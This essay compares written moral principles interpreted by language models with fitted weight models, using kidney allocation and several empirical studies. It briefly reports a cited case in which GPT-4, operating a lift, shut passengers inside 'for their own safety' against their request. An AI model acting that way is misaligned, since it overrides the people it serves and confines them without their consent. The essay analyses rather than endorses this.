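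An and Du's dataset has 680 scenarios that human annotators had disagreed on, each with two possible actions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every scenario under each theory and picked an action, so the labels are Claude's verdicts rather than people's. For the experiment, An and Du kept the 171 scenarios in which the theories disagreed. They used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. Training rewarded the model mainly for choosing the labelled action, with a smaller reward for using words associated with the theory. The test instructions didn't mention any theory, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

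An and Du measured the result with an alignment score, which converts how often the model picks the actions labelled for each of the three theories into shares that add up to 1. Training for utilitarianism raised the utilitarian share from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised the deontological share from 0.207 to 0.657. The share for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and never improved.

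The conversion to shares makes these gains look larger than they are. The rates for two theories can differ by at most 1, and the conversion has to magnify that difference more than fourfold to produce shares as far apart as 0.964 and 0.014. A gain of 0.757 therefore does not mean that the model got 76 per cent more of the scenarios right. The figures are also the best scores from any point in training, and An and Du selected them using the same 50 test scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

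The study is still reasonable evidence that a model can learn a pattern of decisions from about a hundred scenarios and apply it to others. But An and Du's definition of "out-of-distribution" requires only that the test scenarios differ from the training scenarios. They split a single list by position to make the two sets and didn't remove any type of consideration from the training set. Two of the paper's examples are about whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again and whether to help a dying mother end her life. These scenarios differ, but both raise the question of whether good results can justify a killing. To test the model on a new kind of consideration, An and Du would have had to remove, for example, every scenario that involves a promise from the training set and then test the model on promises.

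### A test with a withheld consideration

A brief search found no study that withholds a consideration from both methods and then compares them on dilemmas that contain it. The closest is *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), which fitted weights to ten features that a language model had named after reading everyday moral dilemmas. Among 153 people who made twenty choices each, these features predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random combinations of the same text data. But the study compared weight models only with each other, and the held-out choices came from the same collection of dilemmas as the others. It did not test how well the features transfer from one domain to another.

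The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write several hundred kidney cases in ordinary prose, varying years gained, waiting time and dependants but including no patient who had donated an organ. They would collect people's choices and use them both to fit a weight model and to extract a constitution. They would then write two versions of each test case, identical except that one adds A's donation, and have different people judge each version.

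The quantity to measure is the shift, meaning the change in the share of people who choose A when the donation is added. If the share rises from 47.5 to 80 per cent, the shift is 32.5 points, and a good method should predict about the same. With 400 people judging each version of a case, the margin of error on its shift would be about six points. The proof already settles the weight model's prediction, which is zero. For the written principles, the important comparisons are between different ways of using a language model:

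| What predicts the choice | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Constitution with a majority count | Whether the extracted principles themselves cover the donation |
| Constitution with a language-model executor | How well the whole method predicts the shift |
| The same language model with no constitution | How much of that success it would have had anyway |
| The same language model with an irrelevant constitution | Whether merely having a list of principles changes its answers |
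| Weight model with a donation column and some new judgments | How many judgments the weight model needs to catch up |

If the language model predicted a shift of 30 points with the constitution and 29 without it, the method would look far better than the weight model, but the principles would have contributed almost nothing. If the predictions were 30 and 10, the principles would account for most of the predicted shift.

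The test should include considerations other than donation, because a language model may well have learned from its training text that the American allocation system takes earlier donations into account. Leaving a consideration out of the constitution does not remove it from the interpreting model's training text. Researchers should therefore include some considerations on which people and language models are known to disagree. The original work on extracting constitutions reversed people's choices for the same reason. Researchers should also include facts that most people would think irrelevant, such as a patient's favourite sport. Otherwise, a method that reacts to every new sentence would seem to be good at recognizing moral considerations.

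Finally, the researchers should run the experiment with two sets of earlier cases, one with no sacrifices and one that includes rescuers and carers but no donors. If the constitution predicts the shift better after the second set, people's judgments about some sacrifices have helped it to predict their judgments about another. That would be the best evidence for the argument from general terms. If the two sets do equally well, the predictions probably depend on what the language model had already learned about the word "sacrifice".

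## Do written principles escape imposed features or hide them?

A language model that gives patient A the kidney because of the earlier donation has settled questions that the principle "Favour those who have made sacrifices for others" leaves open. Critics of written principles can turn the point into an argument:

1. To apply a principle, an interpreting model has to decide which facts of the case fall under its words.
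2. The model's training settles that decision.
3. Nobody can tell from the text of the principle how the training settles it.
4. Written principles therefore still depend on imposed features, which are now out of sight.

Even if a constitution reproduced every choice in the hospital's record, its readers might not know why B lost the kidney, or whether B would still lose it if the hospital switched to a different language model.

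Applying a principle requires a decision. Even a principle as simple as "Favour the patient who has waited longer" requires someone to decide whether the wait starts when a patient joins the list or when dialysis begins. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, an annotator has to interpret the case and relate it to principles that may be vague before settling conflicts between them.

Buyl and colleagues seem to allow an exception. They hold that the annotator has no discretion when there is consensus, meaning that at least one principle favours an option and none opposes it. But consensus depends on each principle's vote, and in their experiments GPT-4o supplied those votes. If the votes for three principles all go to B, the executor has nothing left to decide, yet the annotator has already decided what each principle means in this case.

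### Five readings of the same rules

The claims about training and text are easier to test, because several models can apply the same words to the same cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under rules that put human safety above obedience. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut them in the lift for their own safety. Later, under the same rules, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would now do more harm than good.

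For a systematic test, He and colleagues took 56 principles from a constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. They reworded each as a requirement on a chatbot's answer, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five language models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then judged whether each of 1,000 real chatbot answers complied.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the answers. The share was over 85 per cent for two rules, one requiring answers to recognize a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and the other requiring them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

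One dissenter is enough to break unanimity, so these figures overstate how often any two models disagree. Five models form ten pairs. If one model dissents, four of the ten pairs disagree, and if two dissent, six do. So if the models are not unanimous on 85 per cent of answers, two models picked at random disagree on 34 to 51 per cent of all answers. If they are not unanimous on half, the range is 20 to 30 per cent, which fits the 73 per cent agreement between models, or 27 per cent disagreement, that Clifford and colleagues found.

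The task probably caused some of the disagreement. The models had to answer yes or no even when a rule had hardly any bearing on the conversation. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, there is no clear way to tell whether the response shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Letting the models answer "not applicable" would avoid many of these disagreements, so the figures may exaggerate how often models would disagree about a real moral dilemma. The study also had no human judgments of the same responses, so it can't show whether people would have agreed more.

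The models' default leanings are better evidence that training determines how they read a rule. He et al. had the models judge the answers under three conditions: no guidance, instructions to read the rule broadly, and instructions to read it narrowly. Where the broad and narrow readings gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict the model had reached without guidance. All five models leaned towards broad readings, though to different degrees.

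The leaning also depended on the rule. Most models gave narrow readings to a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, and to another about not offending non-western traditions. Broad readings dominated completely for a rule about minimizing existential risks. It is hard to see how a reader could have predicted this from the wording. Clifford and colleagues found that a single model repeats only 81 per cent of its own votes, but random variation is a poor explanation for the leaning because random errors would not lean the same way in all five models.

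### Instructions and rewritten rules

A defender of written principles can reply that the missing guidance can be written down too. Courts have similarly long adopted rules for interpreting statutes, and He and colleagues turned twelve of these into instructions for language models. Two are general approaches, a narrow one that focuses on the literal text and a broad one that focuses on its purpose. The other ten come from a legal manual by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner.

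Two of the ten rules could lead to different verdicts on patient A. The general-terms rule gives general words their full scope, so "sacrifices" would include donating a kidney. The omitted-case rule forbids interpreters to add what the text leaves out, so a strict reader might not count the donation if the principle never mentions donations. The models' verdicts without guidance were often closest to the general-terms and broad readings and furthest from the omitted-case reading. So if a hospital adopted the principle about sacrifices, the model interpreting it would probably count the donation, even though nobody at the hospital had chosen that approach.

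He and colleagues tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that models without instructions had disagreed about most. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, so most instructions helped. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Instructions may help less with the other 51 rules, because the models disagreed less about those to begin with.

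The researchers also tried rewriting rules. For this they used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, and treated its verdicts under the twelve instructions as those of twelve different readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for versions that reduced disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of readers who think an answer complies. D is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives a D of 0.41. The table shows the average D over 5,000 answers for the five rules that had divided the twelve readers most.

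| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
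| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Clearer wording explains only part of these large reductions, because the first three rewrites also replace a duty to act with a prohibition. A pasta recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so every reader can agree that it complies with the new version. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and for each rewrite in the table, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, a hospital that replaced "help patients who have made sacrifices" with "do not penalize patients who have made sacrifices" would have a clearer rule that no longer favours A.

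Twelve readings by one model are also a poor substitute for twelve different readers. The rule on equality and discrimination was one of the two that most divided the five models, yet Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on it varied less across the instructions than its verdicts on any other rule. Qwen2.5-32B evidently read the rule consistently, but other models did not share its reading, so anyone who tested the rule on that model alone would have thought it clear. This strongly supports the claim that training settles how a model reads a rule and that the text does not reveal which reading it will be.

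### Reasons that models tend to propose

Training may also introduce features before anybody applies a principle, because the annotator can only test and reject principles that the discoverer has proposed. If the discoverer never proposes a principle about dependants, the constitution will omit them, even if dependants were the deciding factor in half of the choices.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied the range of reasons language models give. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, somebody with two children refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dataset also includes 51,776 judgments by forum users, each with a verdict and a written reason. Russo and colleagues asked ten language models for as many judgments of each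 dilemma as people had given, also with reasons.

They then used another language model to pick out the moral values in all these reasons. It found 3,783 different expressions, many of them nearly synonymous. Clustering software, GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers reduced these to 60 values.

The ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while the ten that people mentioned most made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models mostly repeated popular values rather than unusual ones. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

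Part of this gap may exist because the models usually received the same request for a concise explanation, while dozens of forum users wrote about each dilemma in their own way. The study also examined reasons for verdicts rather than principles for a constitution, but a discoverer has nearly the same task, since it looks at a verdict and proposes reasons for it. Given this result, a discoverer would probably propose many principles about autonomy and care and few about the less common considerations that make up most of what people mention.

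Russo and colleagues tried to correct this with a method they call dynamic moral profiling. They estimated how often people appeal to each of the 60 values when they discuss a given topic, such as family. Before each judgment, they drew a few values at random according to those frequencies and told the model to use them. An earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), reports that this reduced the share of the top ten values from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent. The method also reduced the average gap between how often people and a panel of all the models found the behaviour acceptable, from 22 percentage points to 8. For the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

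These gains might be smaller on new dilemmas, because the researchers estimated the frequencies from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those about the tested dilemmas. Still, the models could use less common values when somebody named them. Replacing the 60 values with six broad categories from a psychological theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement. The correction therefore depended on a detailed list of values and how often each should come up. The designer of a weight model provides something similar, but Russo and colleagues took their list from people's own reasons.

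### A model without a list of features

Defenders of written principles can object that the argument's conclusion misuses the word "features". Unlike a weight model, a trained language model has no finite list of features. It can respond to A's donation, to the recipient being a stranger rather than a brother, and to a remark that A nearly died in the operation, although no designer provided for any of these. The proof that a weight model must ignore the donation therefore doesn't apply to a language model.

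The objection refutes the conclusion as worded. Written principles do not depend on imposed features the way a weight model does, and this difference matters most when a new kind of consideration arises.

But a model that can respond to any fact may not respond to it as people would. Russo and colleagues' models could have mentioned all 60 values but mostly mentioned ten. A model that responds to everything also responds to things that should not count, such as which of two answers comes first. The critics can therefore keep their argument if they replace "imposed features" with "imposed tendencies". Even without a list of features, training gives a model tendencies to count some facts and not others, and nobody can find these tendencies by reading the constitution.

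### How far shared meaning settles a case

Another objection is that words have public meanings, which limit how a model can interpret them. A model that took "has waited longer" to favour the patient with the shorter wait would be wrong. The evidence partly supports this objection. For 36 of the 56 rules that He and colleagues tested, the five models all agreed on at least half of the answers. The twelve instructions also barely changed how Qwen2.5-32B applied narrow prohibitions, such as those against threats, insults and medical advice.

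Unlike the comparison with human readers, this objection can rebut the argument outright for some principles. If everyone who understands a principle's words would apply them in the same way, the principle hides nothing important. In the kidney example, "Favour the patient who has waited longer" comes close, if the record gives the wait in years. But this principle openly names a feature that a weight model could also include. The principles that might extend to unforeseen facts use words such as "sacrifice" and "stronger claim", which leave more open to the model's interpretation.

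"Sacrifice" lies in between. Nearly everyone would agree that giving a kidney to a stranger is a sacrifice, so shared meaning settles that the principle covers A. It doesn't settle whether raising a child is also a sacrifice, which would help B. It also doesn't settle whether the donation should outweigh three extra years of waiting, and the verdict depends on that. The objection therefore reduces the hidden part of the decision but doesn't remove it.

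Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems. All five models in He and colleagues' study leaned towards broad readings. Models trained on similar text may agree with each other and still differ from the people whose verdicts a constitution is supposed to summarize.

### Rules and human readers

People also have to decide what falls under a rule. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write a series by adding two each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing that this is how to go on. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that an interpretation cannot by itself fix what a rule requires, and that people agree on how to follow rules because they have had similar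 training and share practices.

The same difficulty affects instructions about how to read a constitution. "Give general terms their full scope" is another sentence the model has to interpret, which may be one reason the instructions helped with some of He and colleagues' rules but not others.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a related idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is uncertain whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a general term its open texture. He thought better drafting could not eliminate it, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts. Until somebody arrives with a toy car, they have not considered whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's enjoyment. Similarly, a hospital that adopts a principle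 about sacrifices may never have considered whether a patient who gave up a career to raise children should come before one who gave blood every month.

These comparisons show that people share the problem, but they do not rebut the argument. Wittgenstein's account supports the premise about training. If training and practice settle how people continue a series, it isn't surprising that training also settles how a language model applies a principle. But the comparisons do show that a hospital can't consistently reject language models merely because they have to interpret principles, and then give the same principles to a committee on the assumption that its members won't have to.

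There are still reasons to treat the two differently. Judges who disagree about a statute usually have to give reasons, follow earlier decisions and face possible appeal. But He and colleagues found few comparable safeguards in the methods developers use to train models on written principles. And if a constitution summarizes a group's verdicts, a committee drawn from that group would probably share more of its unstated assumptions than a language model would, though none of the experiments here tested that.

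### Whoever describes the case

Weight models face open texture too. When the hospital records that B has one dependant, a clerk has already decided that someone counts as a dependant. If that person is an adult sister who relies on B for lifts to work, another clerk might have entered zero. The clerk makes this decision once and records it as a number, whereas an interpreting model may have to make a similar decision each time it applies a principle to a case described in prose.

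For both methods, therefore, whoever describes the case helps to select the features, through the choice of words as well as facts. "A has previously donated a kidney" and "A risked major surgery to save a stranger's life" can describe the same event. An annotator applying the principle about sacrifices has much less to decide after reading the second, because the writer has already presented the event as a sacrifice.

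Language models increasingly do this writing too. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of the forum's dilemmas before asking models to judge them, partly so that the models would not recognize posts from their training text. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of rewrites that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. The models therefore judged different text from the forum users, who had judged the original posts.

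The researchers checked the rewrites by asking one group of people about the originals and another about the rewrites. The groups' answers agreed 86 to 92 per cent of the time on questions such as who was telling the story and what the dispute was about. This suggests that the rewrites kept the main events. It is weaker evidence that they kept small details, such as a sarcastic remark, which may be what turned forum users against somebody.

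### Fitting weights to a language model's verdicts

The text of a constitution doesn't show the tendencies of the model that interprets it, but researchers can estimate those tendencies from the model's verdicts, just as they estimate people's trade-offs. They generate cases in which the facts vary systematically, ask the model to judge each case, and fit weights to its verdicts.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this for 75 versions and settings of language models. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars that varied in nine factors, such as age, sex, number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The weights in this study are changes in probability instead of points in a score. In the original Moral Machine data, for example, a weight of 0.49 for sparing the young means that people were 49 percentage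 points more likely to spare the younger person than the older one (*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, 2026).

Takemoto compared each model with people by calculating the distance between their weights:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + ... + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's nine weights, h₁ to h₉ are the human ones, and D now stands for distance. Larger models were closer to people, but a model with ten times as many parameters was only about 21 per cent closer on average. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. In the fitted trend, size accounted for only half of the variation. Models that reasoned step by step were closer to people than other models of similar size, especially among the smaller ones. The human weights are averages from a mostly western group of participants, so a small distance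 doesn't mean that a model's judgments are right, or even typical of a particular country.

A single distance also hides which trade-offs differ. The separate weights can show this, and a clear example is the comparison between GPT-4 and people in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models that are now old.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
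|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's preferences mostly matched people's but were much stronger. A reader of its explanations might have noticed that it favoured pedestrians without realizing that its preference was five times as strong as people's. An update could also change the weights drastically. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a weight of −0.7 for pedestrians over passengers, and the next had a weight of 0.7. In a choice between pedestrians and passengers, the older version spared the pedestrians about 15 per cent of the time and the newer one about 85 per cent. A carmaker using the model to interpret a constitution might have seen its cars'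 priorities change even though the constitution stayed the same.

Studies of kidney allocation have found similar differences. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models the pairs of patients that Freedman and colleagues had shown to people. The models agreed with people about the two most favoured and two least favoured kinds of patient, but often chose differently when age, drinking and health favoured different patients. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first but would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. In another set of difficult cases, the models gave more weight to years of life gained, while people gave more to waiting time.

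Dickerson and colleagues ranked the kinds of patients by how often each won rather than fitting weights. Maximum likelihood would give no finite weights for a model that always follows age, but the changes in probability that Takemoto used do not have this problem. An analyst should still check for strict priorities, which a plain weight model can reproduce only within limits.

More recent models may have quite different tendencies. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 models and settings on a choice between patient A, who had never engaged in some harmful behaviour, and patient B, who had. The models could also leave the decision to chance. Those that reasoned step by step chose A 9.4 per cent of the time and the others 24.7 per cent, both far below the rate among people. On a seven-point scale of how unfair it is to allocate kidneys by past behaviour, the models averaged 5.6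 and people 3.9.

Most of these models apparently disregard a patient's past conduct, whereas several of Dickerson and colleagues' models strongly favoured light drinkers. Both the models and the cases differed, so it is unclear which explains the contrast. Either way, in the kidney example, an interpreting model that rejects penalties for bad conduct might also reject rewards for good conduct, and so might ignore a donation that its constitution seems to cover.

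None of these experiments gave the models a constitution, so they measured default tendencies rather than how models apply one. The hospital could measure this by giving an executor its three principles, on years of life, waiting and dependants, having it judge several hundred generated pairs, and fitting weights to its verdicts. The table compares invented weights for the executor with the weights used earlier for people.

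| Feature | Weight from people's choices | Weight from the executor's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of life gained | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Each year on the waiting list | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Each dependant | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A year of waiting is worth two years of life gained to people, but only half a year to the executor. The executor therefore gives A 4.2 points and B 3.0, and chooses A with probability 0.77 instead of 0.475. The constitution is consistent with either set of weights because it gives no amounts. If the hospital ran the same pairs without the constitution and got the same weights, it would also know that the principles had made no difference to these trade-offs. That can happen with a weak model, as when GPT-3.5-Turbo largely failed to follow constitutions that contradicted its own preferences.

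The method can also show how a model interprets a single word, such as "sacrifice". Suppose an annotator applies the principle about sacrifices to cases that differ in donations and dependants, and its votes yield weights of 2.0 for a donation, −0.1 for each year since the donation and 0.8 for each dependant. A donation from twelve years ago is worth 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, the same as one dependant. The annotator evidently treats raising children as a sacrifice and gives older sacrifices less weight, and the hospital can decide whether it agrees.

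The critics are therefore right that reading a constitution doesn't reveal these trade-offs, but an analyst can discover them by fitting weights to the model's judgments of generated cases. How much the analyst discovers depends on which facts vary across the cases. If every patient is called A or B, the analyst can't tell from the weights whether the model would treat two patients differently because of their names.

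## Combining features named by a language model with fitted weights

Fitting weights to a language model's verdicts reveals its trade-offs only after it has made them. A hospital could instead have the language model record only the features of each case, then compute the verdict with a formula whose weights are fitted to people's choices. This combined design is close to a constitution with a majority count, which is already a weight model with equal weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas used a version of the combined design on everyday moral dilemmas.

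### Stories about breaking rules

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, applied the design to MoralExceptQA, a benchmark of 148 short stories in which somebody may be breaking a rule. Some stories are about jumping a queue and others about damaging a neighbour's property. The rest concern an invented rule at a summer camp against cannonballing into the pool, because the splashes would ruin the art that children are making in a tent beside it. In one of these, a girl jumps in to escape a bee that is attacking her. Many people judged each story, and the benchmark records the share who found the act acceptable.

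The researchers divided the work between a language model and a formula in several ways. In the version that relied most on the language model, GPT-4 read all the stories about one rule and listed the most important information for judging them. In the property stories, a stranger pays a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's house, and one item on GPT-4's list was whether anyone had threatened Hank's son. GPT-4 also chose how to score each item, such as 0 or 1 for the threat, and scored every story. A linear regression, which is a weighted sum fitted to data, then predicted people's judgments from these scores.

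In another version, the questions came from earlier psychological studies, so GPT-4 only had to answer them. For the pool stories, the questions included whether the splashing would distract the children in the tent and how much the child needed to jump. GPT-4 answered the distraction question on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers coded these answers as 1 to 4 before fitting a regression.

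The version that relied most on existing science also replaced the regression, where it could, with a cognitive model, a formula that psychologists had proposed to explain how people judge such cases. For the property stories, the formula was:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(offer − β × cost))

Here p is the probability that a person finds the act acceptable, "offer" is what the stranger pays Hank, and "cost" is the price of reversing the damage. β sets how much a dollar of damage counts against a dollar of payment, and γ sets how sharply judgments respond to the difference between the offer and β times the cost. This is a weight model with two features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 2, γ is 0.005, and Hank gets 1,000 dollars for doing damage that would cost 400 dollars to reverse. The difference is 1,000 − 800 = 200, so p is 0.73. If the damage cost 600 dollars to reverse, p would be 0.27.

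### Where the reported gains came from

In a 2023 workshop abstract, Kwon and colleagues reported that their method beat the previous best result on MoralExceptQA by 20 points in F1 and 18 points in accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall. For the answer "acceptable", precision is the share of a model's "acceptable" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of acceptable acts that the model labels "acceptable". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The table gives the results from the later paper. The last column is the average gap between the predicted probability of acceptance and the share of people who accepted the act.

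| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with a moral reasoning prompt | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| Features and values from GPT-4, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features, values from GPT-4, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features, values from GPT-4, cognitive models | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
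| Psychologists' features, values from people, cognitive models | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The gains of 20 and 18 points are the differences between the top row, InstructGPT, and the best rows that use GPT-4's values. InstructGPT is an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 closes nearly all of the gap by itself. GPT-4 alone is even slightly more accurate than the combined versions that use its values, by at most one percentage point. Most of the gains therefore come from the newer language model rather than the combination. A brief search found no scores for models released since, but they would probably do better than GPT-4 on their own, leaving less room for a formula to improve the results.

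The improvement in the last column is more interesting, because GPT-4's direct answers predicted poorly how much people disagreed. But the comparison favors the combination, since the regressions learned from people's judgments and GPT-4 alone did not. The main text of the paper also doesn't mention any held-out stories, so Kwon and colleagues may have tested the regressions on the same stories they fitted them to. A fairer test would fit a weight to GPT-4's own answers too. This would probably improve GPT-4's results a lot, since it also did very badly on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes.

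A separate experiment gives better evidence for the combination. It used stories about a powerful fishing hook that does no harm if one person uses it but could wipe out the fish if everybody does. The cognitive model is a formula that compares how well off people would be if nobody used the hook with how well off they would be if everyone interested did. GPT-4's direct verdicts were right only half the time, with an average gap of 0.44. When GPT-4 estimated the consequences and the formula was used to calculate the verdict, every verdict was right and the gap fell to 0.13. However, psychologists had developed the formula for this kind of case, so they already knew which features mattered.

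In the workshop version, Kwon and colleagues tested the features that the language model had named by changing their values in a story, such as by adding or removing a threat, and asking the model for a new verdict without any examples to follow. They report that the features did affect its verdicts, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just listed features that sounded plausible. The test doesn't show that the features matter to people. The fishing stories also show that a model can name or measure a feature without using it, since GPT-4 estimated the consequences almost perfectly there but didn't take them into account in its own verdicts.

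GPT-4's estimates could also be too accurate to predict people's judgments well. People often overestimated the cost of repairing Hank's damage, and they judge by their own estimates, so GPT-4's better estimates made the predictions worse. This helps to explain why values supplied by people gave the best results in the table. But a hospital that wants to decide well would presumably prefer the correct figure.

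### Finding features without asking for reasons

A language model asked which considerations matter may list the ones it produces most often, such as autonomy, which dominated the reasons in Russo and colleagues' study. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead take the features from the data in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, first released in October 2025. They analysed seven datasets in which people chose between two answers, most of which were written by chatbots.

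The method starts with an embedding of each answer, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a list that represents how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret it. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to compress this list into 32 numbers and reconstruct the original from them. It is "sparse" because only about four of the 32 can be nonzero for any one pair. With so few available, the network reconstructs the list best if each number captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that the first answer has more of that feature, and a negative value means that the second does.

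To name each feature, GPT-5 looks at five pairs with high values and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values better than chance would explain. They then fit weights to people's choices by logistic regression, which has the same formula as the weight models described earlier, and adjust for the difference in length between the answers.

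People's choices enter only at this last step, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI shows the language model which answer won when asking it to propose reasons. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, no number of choices can show which view people prefer.

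The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives the first answer a higher score in a pair where the person chose it than in a pair where the person chose the second answer. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over the seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a language model trained directly on the choices. By the paper's calculation, the features achieve 67 per cent of that model's improvement over guessing and 84 per cent of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. These figures imply that most of the loss occurs in the embeddings, before the autoencoder reduces them to a few features.

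The features also overlapped somewhat with the reasons people gave. In one dataset, participants wrote down why they preferred an answer, and a language model judged that 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. It also judged that 33 per cent matched at least one of four features picked at random from the inactive ones, so many of the matches were probably loose.

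People can find a preference they should reject by looking at the weights. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often chose toxic answers over proper refusals. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the choices in which this feature was strongest. A model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2 per cent on a safety test, up from 8.9 per cent, and did about as well as before on other tests.

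But a weight can mislead anyone who reads only the feature's label. In another dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. These answers seem to have lost because they raised sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the participants were politically in the centre or on the left. A developer who read the weight as a general dislike of sustainability might build a model that avoids the subject even when somebody asks about it.

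Weights can also differ between people. Movva and colleagues let each participant's weights vary around the average and looked for the features on which people differed most. Participants generally disliked answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points, but the fitted model implies that 18 per cent preferred them. Estimating a separate weight for this one feature from 16 of a participant's conversations raised AUC on that person's other conversations by 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but the researchers deliberately adjusted only style, to avoid answers that echoed people's political views. Named weights make it easy to restrict the adjustment in this way.

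Other researchers have built features in similar ways. *SparseRM* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a language model's internal representations instead of to embeddings of finished answers. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) defines each feature as a yes-or-no statement that a language model checks against every text. This removes the step of describing a numerical feature afterwards, though a language model still has to interpret the statement.

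### A donation in the case notes

Suppose the hospital keeps prose notes on its patients, and A's notes include the sentence "Gave a kidney to a stranger twelve years ago." A language model reads the notes and proposes a new feature, "has donated an organ", which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Searching a weight model's prediction errors could not have revealed this feature. A's score is now 2.4 + w, where w is the weight of a donation, and B's is still 2.5.

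Naming the feature does not supply w. If no earlier patient had donated, the recorded choices still fit every value of w equally well, and statisticians say that such a weight is not identified. Software can easily hide the problem, because many fitting programs discourage large weights by maximizing

log-likelihood − λw²

where λ is a small positive number. The log-likelihood is the same for every w, so the penalty alone determines the answer, which is exactly zero. The hospital's table of weights would then show 0.00 for donations, just as if people had considered them and found them irrelevant.

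The language model can reread the old notes and fill in the new column for every earlier patient, provided the hospital kept the notes as well as the three original columns. But this helps to estimate the new weight only if the people who judged those cases had read the notes too. If they saw only the years gained, the years waited and the dependants, a donation mentioned in the notes cannot have influenced them. The estimated weight for donation would then tend towards zero, even if they would have cared about it had they known.

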